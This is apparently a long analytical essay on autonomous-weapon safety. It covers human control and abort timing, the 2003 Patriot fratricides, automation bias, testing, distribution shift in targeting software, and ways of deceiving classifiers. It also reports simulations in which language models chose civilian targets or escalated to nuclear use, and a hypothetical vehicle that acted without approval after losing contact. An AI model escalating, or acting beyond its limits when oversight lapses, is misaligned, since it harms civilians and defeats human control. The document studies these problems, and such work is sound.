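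Limiting a weapon to equipment does not remove every judgement. An air-defence radar on the roof of an apartment block emits the same signal as one in a field, and a radar-seeking drone such as the Harpy would home in on either. Both radars are military objectives, but attacking the one on the apartment block might kill 50 people. Somebody still has to assess proportionality, and if the weapon cannot, the commander has to do it beforehand by keeping the search area away from housing. The article acknowledges that weapons aimed at equipment can strike civilian objects by mistake.

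The reply applies to missile defences and anti-ship weapons, but not to a drone that hunts individual soldiers. Defending that drone requires the article's more doubtful claims about recognising uniforms and surrender. The brigade's munition falls somewhere in between, because its target profile is a vehicle, but the vehicle's crew can surrender.

Whether a weapon continues to attack only permitted targets depends partly on how its engineers restricted it. A seeker that only receives radar signals cannot be used to target people without new hardware. An image classifier that recognises tanks may need only a software update to recognise people, so the restriction lasts only as long as its users want to keep it. Assaad and Dorsey describe how the Pentagon's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and was later used by its operators for targeting, beyond its original purpose.

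## Safe as being under human control

Every method of keeping a weapon to its targeting restrictions, from a strict score threshold to Arkin's ethical governor, lets some errors through. People who define safety as human control therefore consider a weapon safe only if somebody can notice its mistake, stop the attack and answer for the result.

A supervisor is useful because people and software mostly make different mistakes. The operator watching the brigade's munition may spot the muddy red cross that the classifier missed, or may have heard that a clinic moved into the school last week. A supervisor can also keep a software error from being repeated. If one soldier mistakes a tractor for a tank, the soldier next to him may not, but 500 munitions with the same classifier will probably all make that mistake. Someone who recognises the error after the first attack can stop the remaining munitions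 if there is a way to communicate with them.

The law is a further reason for human control, because it requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A commander who learns after launch that the column in the weapon's search area is a convoy of refugees can do that only if the link to the weapon still works. Critics of autonomous weapons also fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm, since a court cannot try a weapon. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) develops a theory of the kind of control that would prevent this gap.

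### What makes control "meaningful"

Article 36, a British non-profit organisation, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The word "meaningful" matters because a person can take part in an attack without controlling it. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop, but the weapon would attack the same targets if the light triggered it automatically.

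Moyes's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) acknowledges that campaigners and states have used "meaningful human control" in different ways. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) applies the phrase to the selection and engagement of targets. It borrows Article 36's view that people should control when, where and how a force uses a weapon, against what or whom, and with what effects. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) lists predictable, reliable and transparent technology first among its requirements.

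*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) relays four elements that most definitions of human control share. Operators need enough training and clear enough information to make informed decisions. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Designers must have tested the weapon thoroughly enough to show that it behaves predictably and reliably, and an accountability framework must cover the weapon's whole life, from design to retirement. An off switch is only a small part of this. The list also makes predictability a condition of control, since an operator who cannot tell what the weapon will do next will not know when to stop it.

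Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set a more abstract standard with two conditions. "Tracking" requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Their account builds on "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, people control an action in this sense if it comes from their own way of making decisions, and that way responds to reasons.

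On this theory, a radio link is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. If a tank's crew climbs out with raised hands, the commander has a reason not to attack, and a munition that can't respond to that reason fails the tracking condition, however good its link. A munition with no radio could count as under control if it recognised surrender reliably and an identifiable officer had launched it. This view is coherent, but it gives up much of control's value as a safeguard, because tracking then depends on the same perception software whose errors the supervisor was supposed to catch. Engineers usually use "control" more narrowly, to mean that people can monitor the weapon and stop or correct it in time.

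### Before, during and after the attack

Commanders exercise most of their control over the brigade's munition before launch. The commander decides whether to launch, and the crew loads the limits and the target profile. None of this needs a radio or quick reactions, but these decisions go out of date as people and vehicles move.

During the attack, an operator may be able to approve a target, veto it or abort the dive. These controls differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. A munition that requires approval will not attack, while one subject only to a veto will, whether the operator agreed with the target, was looking at another screen or never received the picture. An abort comes later, when the munition is already diving and the operator has limited time to act.

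After an attack, people can still exercise control by recalling other munitions of the same type, fixing the software or withdrawing the weapon from service. This comes too late for the first victims but may save many others, especially if the investigation is quick. If an army launches 50 munitions a day and needs three days to trace a wrongful strike to a software fault, it will launch another 150 with the same fault in the meantime. The Department of Defense requires monitoring of weapons in service to identify when a change in the design or operating environment calls for more testing. A new version needs senior approval again if its algorithms or intended targets differ too much for the earlier approval to cover it. A thorough repair may therefore take a while, and until it is finished the only quick remedy is to stop using the weapon.

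### The chain behind an abort

Stopping an attack in progress takes a series of steps, and the attack goes ahead if any one of them fails. The munition has to report its state correctly, including its target. The radio link has to carry the report. The operator has to notice that something is wrong and decide to intervene. The command then has to reach the munition, and the munition still has to be able to carry it out.

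Suppose the picture takes 1 second to reach the operator, who needs 3 seconds to notice the error and 1.5 to decide. The command takes half a second to arrive, and the munition needs 1 second to pull out of its dive. Aborting the strike therefore takes 7 seconds. If the munition starts its dive 600 metres from the target and flies at 60 metres per second, the dive lasts 10 seconds and the operator has 3 seconds to spare. At 150 metres per second, the dive lasts 4 seconds, and the munition hits the target just as the operator notices the error.

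An operator can abort a strike only if the dive lasts longer than the total reaction time. The faster munition would have to start its dive at least 1,050 metres away to give the operator 7 seconds. Designers can also have it circle above the target until the operator has looked at the picture, which makes the length of the dive much less important. Waiting like this is usually possible for a loitering munition but not for an interceptor facing a ballistic missile.

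Enough time does not guarantee a successful abort. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the radio works. If it works, there is a 0.6 chance that the operator notices the error, and if the operator notices, there is a 0.9 chance that the abort comes in time. The chance of stopping a wrong attack is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.43, so more than half of the wrong attacks go ahead even though each step is more likely than not to succeed. The table varies one figure at a time, again with invented numbers.

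| Situation | Radio works | Error noticed | Abort in time | Wrong attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One munition, slow dive | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Enemy jamming | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Six munitions per operator | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Fast dive | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5% |

The result can never be higher than the chance that the weakest step succeeds. A perfect radio would raise the first row only to 54%, because the operator would still miss four errors in ten. Spending the money on a better display that raised the chance of noticing from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring it to 65%. Human control that stops 43% of wrong attacks is worth having, but a classifier with a tenth of the false positives would prevent 90% of them, so it would be a mistake to accept a poor classifier because an operator is watching.

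The figures have to be conditional on the earlier steps and come from the same circumstances. A radio's reliability on a quiet range can't usefully be combined with an operator's performance in battle. In practice the steps tend to fail together, because enemies jam most heavily when they are under attack, which is also when the operator is busiest and several munitions may be diving at once.

Having one operator supervise many weapons requires fewer people, but it quickly uses up the operator's attention. Suppose each munition presents a possible target every four minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to examine it. Twelve munitions would take up all of the operator's time. With six, the other five take up 100 seconds out of every 240, so when one munition wrongly starts a dive, there is about a 40% chance that the operator is looking at another one. An alarm can direct the operator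 to the right screen, but only for errors that the software detects.

### What a weapon does when it loses its link

A munition has to infer from silence that its link has failed, because no message can reach it once the link is down. In a simple design, the control station sends a short signal every second, and the munition treats the link as lost after, say, five seconds without one. If the limit were much shorter, the munition would start its lost-link routine every time it flew behind a hill. But a fast munition needs only four seconds for its dive, so if the link failed during the dive, the munition would strike before the five-second limit was reached.

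Designers have to decide what the munition does when it loses the link. It can continue the mission, which makes it most useful against an enemy with jammers but leaves the operator with no control. It can loiter until the link comes back. This works well if a hill is blocking the signal, but badly if the jammer is travelling with the tanks, because the battery will probably run out first. It can fly home, but it needs a position fix to do so, may lead the enemy to the crew and has to land with a live warhead. Or it can destroy itself, which rules out a wrong attack but drops wreckage somewhere in the box and gives an easy defence to any enemy who can trigger it.

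The munition's response to a lost link can change during the flight. It could loiter and eventually destroy itself if the link fails before an operator has approved a target, but complete its dive if the link fails afterwards. The link then has to work only while an operator looks at the picture and approves the target, and nobody is killed without that review. But once the link has failed, the brigade can't call off the attack if the tank's crew surrenders during the last ten seconds.

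The Department of Defense does not require a weapon to break off just because it loses contact with its operator. Under the Directive, a weapon must stop or ask its operator for input only if it cannot stay within its limits. A munition still inside its permitted area at minute 20 may therefore continue without a link, if its commander launched it on that understanding. A stricter army could make contact with the operator one of the limits.

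### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The best-documented failures of human supervision over an automated weapon come from the invasion of Iraq and involve Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight at the edge of space, where there would be little to confuse with a warhead, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes among friendly aircraft.

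On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew fired in self-defence, and both airmen died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists a series of failures behind the launch:

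- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted friend-or-foe signal. Its equipment had probably lost power, a fault that might not show up in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.
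- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so it had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The crew followed its rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence reported that the crew had about one minute to decide and that, if it had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may refer to different stages of the engagement. The problem would be mainly lack of time if the crew had ten seconds, but mainly training and information if it had a minute. The ministry also reported that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system,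 which favours the second explanation.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched them back to ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile for its seeker to find, the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that was nearby.

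In this case, the human control added after the first accident helped cause the second. The standby rule was supposed to add a human decision, but the command the director understood as "prepare" had become the command to fire. The Department of Defense now requires interfaces to show clearly which actions operators must perform and which the system will perform, and a display that met this standard might have saved the pilot.

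The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence over the whole campaign a substantial success, since Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and none of them did any damage. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same campaign. With about 60 Patriot units operating, there were potentially millions of occasions to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen. This is the base-rate problem again, since the two wrong engagements were a tiny number compared with 41,000 flights but made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units.

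The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

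Fault for the shoot-downs is open to dispute. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not used Patriot's option to end an engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted and attributes it to hindsight. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents, uses the shoot-downs as one of its cases. It opens with the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. These cases weaken the claim that human control guarantees accountability, because although there is always a person to blame, that person may have had the least power to prevent the accident.

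### Why supervisors stop checking

Hawley doubts that people can supervise automation well enough for more operator involvement to be a remedy. Humans are "very poor" at this, he writes, because they have to stay alert for long periods when nothing happens and then understand an unusual situation at once. The general who asked him to investigate the shoot-downs described the task as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

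More reliable machines can make human control harder to maintain. Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found a robot's performance is one of the main influences on how much people trust it. If an operator sees 20 attacks a day and the software is wrong about one in 10, the operator meets two errors a day and keeps checking. If it is wrong about one in 1,000, an error comes up every 50 days on average, and the operator may well have stopped checking carefully by then.

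Psychologists call unwarranted reliance on a machine's output automation bias. Hawley found it among the Patriot crews, but he attributes it to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training, which consisted largely of what investigators called rote drills, did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and never tested whether they could. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

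Evidence from controlled experiments is more mixed. Right or wrong labels had no significant effect on the Australian officer cadets, who could judge the simple scenes for themselves. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a much larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public who faced no danger or long shifts, so the experiment is better evidence of who over-relies on AI than of how often a trained crew would.

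In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct the problems of 2003. It also tried a larger command post, because two people in a van could no longer manage the engagements. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reported in 2007 that simulated shoot-downs of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Training for the test had also gone badly, so it is hard to separate the new design's faults from the crews' lack of preparation. Either way, supervision was still unreliable after three years of attention from generals and investigators.

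Human approval can become a formality even when operators do not have to decide within seconds. One intelligence officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked and added nothing except a stamp of approval. This is compatible with the Israeli military's account of independent checks, because analysts may not have time for the examinations that the rules require.

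### How to test for control

A test of human control must measure the people and the weapon together. The basic method is to introduce faults without warning and see whether the operators stop the attack. After the shoot-downs, the Defense Science Board asked for training with "unbriefed surprises", and the same idea works for testing. An operator who knows the next run contains an error will look for it, which operators in the field stop doing.

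For the brigade's munition, evaluators could use a simulator that reproduces the real control station. In most simulated attacks, the software picks a proper target. In about one in 20, the evaluators introduce an error: the software marks an ambulance as a personnel carrier, a corner of the box shifts by a kilometre, the video freezes while the clock keeps running, or the munition ignores the first abort command. The operators should be ordinary soldiers with the same training that units will get, and they should work full shifts because vigilance fades over hours.

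The trial should also vary whether the link is clear or jammed and whether each operator handles one munition or six, which gives four combinations. If evaluators want 30 faults in each, they need 120 faults, which means 2,400 simulated attacks at one fault in 20. Evaluators could run fewer attacks by making faults more common, but operators would then learn to expect them, and the trial would overstate how well operators do in the field.

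Evaluators should record four things:

- how many of the faults the operators detected;
- how long it took from the start of the fault until the munition broke off;
- how many wrong attacks they stopped in each combination of jamming and workload;
- how many proper attacks they stopped by mistake.

The last figure helps detect operators who abort everything. The average time to abort can be misleading. Suppose five operators each try to abort a wrong attack during a 10-second dive, and they take 5, 6, 6, 7 and 11 seconds. The average is 7 seconds, but one of the attacks still hits its target. The share of aborts that arrive in time is a more useful measure.

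It also helps to run the same simulated attacks with nobody supervising. If the munition makes as many wrong attacks with an operator as without one, the operator has control in name only. Testers should then fly the munition a few times without a warhead, because a simulator includes only the radio delays and jamming that its programmers put into it.

In the 2006 test that Hawley describes, the crews struggled, and the testers rewrote the planned events to work around their weaknesses. He calls the result "hollow", a term he takes from government auditors for a test that meets the requirement to hold one but teaches nobody anything about the system. Programme managers had to submit a plan for correcting faulty equipment, but the evaluator had no authority to demand one for faulty training. The evaluator of a control trial needs that authority, because the faults it finds will often be in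 the training.

### Moving control to before the launch

Critics can take this as proof that human control of a fast weapon is a fiction. If the dive lasts four seconds, the operator is busy with five other munitions and the enemy is jamming the radio, then the human "on the loop" is present but has no realistic chance to intervene. Adding a slow human step can also be dangerous. Hawley himself accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm operators who tried to check every shot.

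The US Department of Defense waives its senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel targets (objects, not people). Supervisors have the least time to intervene in such attacks, so the exemption makes sense only if most of the protection comes from something other than supervision, such as the narrow range of targets and the small area the weapon defends.

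Supporters of human control can similarly reply that a commander who cannot intervene during an attack can still control it by setting tight limits beforehand. The brigade gave its munition 100 square kilometres and 40 minutes. If it had instead chosen a box of 2 km by 2 km and a limit of 5 minutes, the munition, flying at 100 km/h with a 500-metre camera strip, could have searched about 4.2 square kilometres, enough to cover the whole box once. The crew could have checked the box with a reconnaissance drone just before launch, and not much would change in five minutes. Multiplying area by time gives 20 instead of 4,000, so by that measure the commander leaves 200 times less to chance. However, the crew would have to know fairly precisely where the tanks are.

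Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that continuous supervision is too easy for an enemy to disrupt and removes the speed that makes autonomy useful. They base their proposal on mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and how much risk to accept, but lets them decide how to do it. Devitt had introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a somewhat different idea, in which commanders leave instructions in advance for a range of situations, much as patients do for their doctors. In the newer version, the machine acts on its own within the bounds of the commander's intent, and the existing rules of military responsibility apply to the unit as a whole. Hepworth and colleagues consider the responsibility gap mostly an illusion, because people always make the decisions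 that lead to deployment.

An example from Hepworth and colleagues shows how much this requires of the machine. In a fictional battle, an unmanned ground vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle requests guidance, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour once contact returns, and Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's decision as the sort of initiative expected of a good human subordinate.

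That may be right for an ambulance, where stopping could kill the patient. But a weapon that behaved the same way would gain authority by losing contact, just when nobody could correct it. A munition following this logic might leave its box to pursue a retreating tank, on the grounds that the commander wanted the tank destroyed. The Department of Defense instead requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to stop or ask for human input. Meaningful human command is compatible with that rule only if the commander can mark some limits as absolute. Hepworth and colleagues call for guardrails, and they acknowledge that designing them is an unsolved technical and governance problem. They also accept that people may not be able to predict what the machine will do in every circumstance, and aim instead to shape its decisions through constraints and preferences.

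Setting limits before launch is therefore a real form of control, and probably the only one that works for very fast weapons. But it does not provide an independent check on the weapon's mistakes. If the classifier mistakes an ambulance for a personnel carrier within those limits, nobody will intervene. The commander controls the outcome only as far as he or she can foresee what the weapon will do under the chosen conditions.

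## Safe as behaving predictably in unfamiliar conditions

A commander who cannot intervene after launch has to decide beforehand whether the attack will be lawful, which requires predicting what the weapon will do. Proportionality compares *expected* civilian harm with *anticipated* military advantage, and the duty to choose the less harmful weapon also depends on predicting each weapon's effects. A commander who can't say how the munition will behave in the permitted area can't make either comparison. This is the best argument for treating predictability as the core of safety. A low error rate on the test range and tight limits on time and area protect civilians only if the weapon behaves in the actual attack roughly as people expected.

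In war, military AI will meet conditions that its tests did not include. If evaluators distinguish five kinds of weather, three of light, four seasons, six kinds of terrain, four viewing angles and three states of the target (intact, camouflaged or damaged), there are 4,320 combinations, and these still omit smoke, floods and columns of refugees on tractors. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concludes that autonomous systems will not always perform in the field as they did in testing, and that some of their failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

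A weapon that adheres better to its targeting restrictions in familiar conditions can still behave unpredictably in unfamiliar ones. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes a weapon that can fight lawfully in most conditions and examines the remaining risk. That risk also makes it harder to hold people responsible. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) describe a paradox in which everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, yet it may be impossible to blame anyone for a specific failure that nobody could have anticipated. A commander can therefore expect some kind of harm without knowing when or how it will happen.

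Predictability alone does not make a weapon safe. The quadcopters near Bakhmut, which reportedly had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, were highly predictable. A commander needs predictability to judge an attack, but the attack may still turn out to be unlawful.

### What there is to predict

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is how consistent a system's performance is with its past performance, and operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its particular actions. For the brigade's munition, the first is a matter of whether a classifier that found 95% of the tanks on the test range will find about 95% of those in the box, and the second is a matter of how well people can anticipate which vehicle it will dive on, and where.

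Even if a munition performed exactly as it had on the range, the crew could not know in advance which vehicle it would strike, because that depends on who drives through the camera's view. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes all autonomous systems as unpredictable to a degree because their environment triggers them. A land mine is an extreme case. It may work every time, but nobody knows who will step on it. A smaller search area and a shorter time limit greatly reduce this kind of uncertainty, while a better classifier does little to reduce it.

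Understandability concerns why a system does what it does. People can predict things they don't understand, as sailors did when they steered by compass before physicists could explain magnetism. They can also understand things they can't predict, such as the roll of a die. In weapons, understanding is most useful when conditions are new. A crew can work out that its classifier will miss a tank parked overnight if they know it relies on engine heat, but not if they know only the 95% figure. Article 36 similarly argues that users need a sufficient understanding of a weapon because they lose predictability without it. Spazian and colleagues add that neither predictability nor understandability is fixed or universally measurable. Both depend partly on the surroundings and on the person, so the engineer who wrote the software may foresee a failure that would surprise the soldier who launches the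 weapon.

Predictability is also different from robustness. For example, in a region where 20% of days are foggy, a sensor that always fails in fog would work on only 80% of days, but a commander with a weather forecast could avoid nearly all of its failures. Another sensor might fail on just 5% of days, with no pattern that anyone has found. It would be more robust, but nobody could plan around its failures. Which sensor is safer depends on what happens when it fails. If a failure makes the munition break off its attack, the second sensor is clearly better. If a failure makes the munition attack the wrong vehicle, a commander may reasonably prefer the sensor that fails in fog.

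### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Most unexpected behavior in image classifiers comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. A classifier learns whatever features happen to separate the categories in its training pictures. If nearly all the tanks in those pictures stood on dusty ground, the classifier may rely partly on dust to identify tanks. Testing it on more pictures from the same places won't reveal this.

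*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "brittleness" for a rapid fall in performance outside the training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would expect not to matter.

In 2021, Air Force general Daniel Simpson described a well-known military example, an experimental target recognition program that had performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When the program received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson was more worried that the program's confidence stayed at about 90%. A confidence threshold would have done little to stop a munition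 from acting on these errors. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

His figures are rounded, and he didn't say how many images the trial used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which of them caused the drop in accuracy. Press reports also disagree about the target, which is a surface-to-air missile in HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* and a surface-to-surface missile in Defense One. The trial is good evidence that accuracy can collapse while confidence stays high, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens.

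Reports conflict on how accurate the Pentagon's Project Maven software was at first. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the programme, relays that its early detections were wrong more than half the time. The two figures could both be right if 80% was the share of real objects that the software found, because false detections can outnumber correct ones when real objects are rare.

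The drop in performance between locations is easier to interpret. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, dropping to 30% or less in snow, according to the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*.

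Retraining can often correct for distribution shift. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the American targeting cell responded in early 2022, when Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team collected more satellite images, had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight and used the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. The software then started to find things. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a single algorithm can need up to 10,000 accurately labelled images. A munition that first encounters snow during its attack cannot be retrained this way, because it has no images to learn from and nobody to label them.

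Moving the software from an analyst's screen to a drone is harder still. Manson reports that the military adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on extensive data on Chinese ships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, but automatic target recognition had not succeeded on these drones by the time of her book. She blames late deliveries, the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, and the algorithms themselves, so the failure is only partly evidence about distribution shift.

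Varied training data may not be enough to make a weapon behave predictably in unfamiliar conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but validated only in temperate Europe. Each time engineers adjust the software to do better in European trials, it may get a little worse in the tropics, and the European trials would not reveal this. Adjusting software until it passes the available test is common in most engineering.

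### Enemies who look for errors

Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* points out that a self-driving car also meets strange objects and bad weather, but pedestrians have no reason to trick it. Soldiers do have a reason to trick a munition, so test results predict performance less well in war than on the road. Suppose that in a test with a natural mixture of tanks, the classifier mistakes one tank in 100 for a lorry because a certain kind of netting hides the turret. An enemy who discovers this can put the same netting on every tank, which raises the error rate from 1% to 100% without any change to the software.

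Decoys cause attacks instead of preventing them. A brigade that fires at an inflatable tank wastes a munition, and it may also harm civilians if the decoy stands beside an inhabited house instead of in a field. Disguising military equipment as civilian objects does more lasting damage. If the enemy disguises its tanks as sheds, engineers can retrain the classifier on pictures of disguised tanks, but this may also make it more likely to attack real sheds, which puts farmers at risk.

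Some errors can occur without anyone trying to deceive the system. Law in Action reports Holland Michel's warning that a speck of dust on a sensor could, in a particular light, lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as a military one. It also notes that a weapon developed using examples of Russian uniforms will be less reliable against Chinese ones. The uniform problem is easy to foresee and test for, unlike the dust problem, which depends on a coincidence of dust and light that may never recur.

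### Software that changes and weapons that react to each other

A weapon that keeps learning in the field gradually becomes different from the one evaluators tested. Lundgren and Wood consider it almost impossible for such a weapon to pass military testing. Retraining software between missions creates the same problem more slowly. The overnight retraining in 2022 improved Maven's performance in Ukraine, but it could also have made the software worse at something nobody checked.

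Smaller changes can matter as much. The small language model that Li and colleagues compressed broke far more legal constraints afterwards, so testing the original would have been a poor guide to how the compressed version behaved. Performance can also decline after deployment even if nobody changes the software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list this as "drift", which may happen because the world changes. For example, a classifier trained to recognise tanks may become less reliable if crews start to weld cages over their turrets.

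Two systems that are each predictable alone can also behave unexpectedly when they interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together they raised the price by about 27% each round. At one round a day, a book that started at $100 would pass $1 million in 39 days. Someone who knew what one program was doing could have predicted the other exactly.

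Opposing armies do not share their software, so neither can test how its weapons will interact with the other's. Spazian and colleagues warn of hidden interactions between autonomous systems, including members of the same swarm, that create feedback loops. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that interprets warning shots as an attack and returns fire. If the other side's patrol has a similar rule, one false detection could start an exchange of fire that nobody on either side ordered. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, also expect autonomous weapons to create opportunities for unintended escalation. These scenarios are hypothetical, but this kind of escalation does not require a malfunction.

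### Language models that give different advice in the same crisis

A language model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, usually by drawing at random from a list of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same question can therefore get different answers, which matters if a staff officer is asking how to respond to an attack.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models the same simulated crisis repeatedly, let them answer in their own words and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five models' answers varied enough to suggest substantive differences, and some recommendations had almost nothing in common. Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but rewording a question without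 changing its meaning still changed the answers. In most of the models, rewording caused at least as much inconsistency as random sampling had.

GPT-4o was also inconsistent in Drinkall's simulated crises. It chose civilian targets in some runs but not in others, so an evaluator who watched one run would have learned little about what it would do in the next.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports a larger swing in behaviour. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them, so anyone who saw only those games would have thought it cautious. When the game had a deadline, it escalated sharply and won most of the time.

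There are good reasons to distrust the 95% figure. It comes from only 21 games, the rules offered nuclear options, and a model playing a president in a game may behave differently from one advising a headquarters. The objection about the rules applies less to the effect of the deadline, because the same options were available with and without one, but the small number of games is still a problem.

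Decision-support software has also given uneven advice in real military trials. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that officials were enthusiastic about such software even though it still proposed some bad or nonsensical options. These findings concern planning software, and it would be wrong to extend them to every weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always transfer to another. An ordinary image classifier gives practically the same score each time it processes the same picture, so when the brigade's munition surprises people, it will be because it is processing new pictures.

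### What each safeguard assumes

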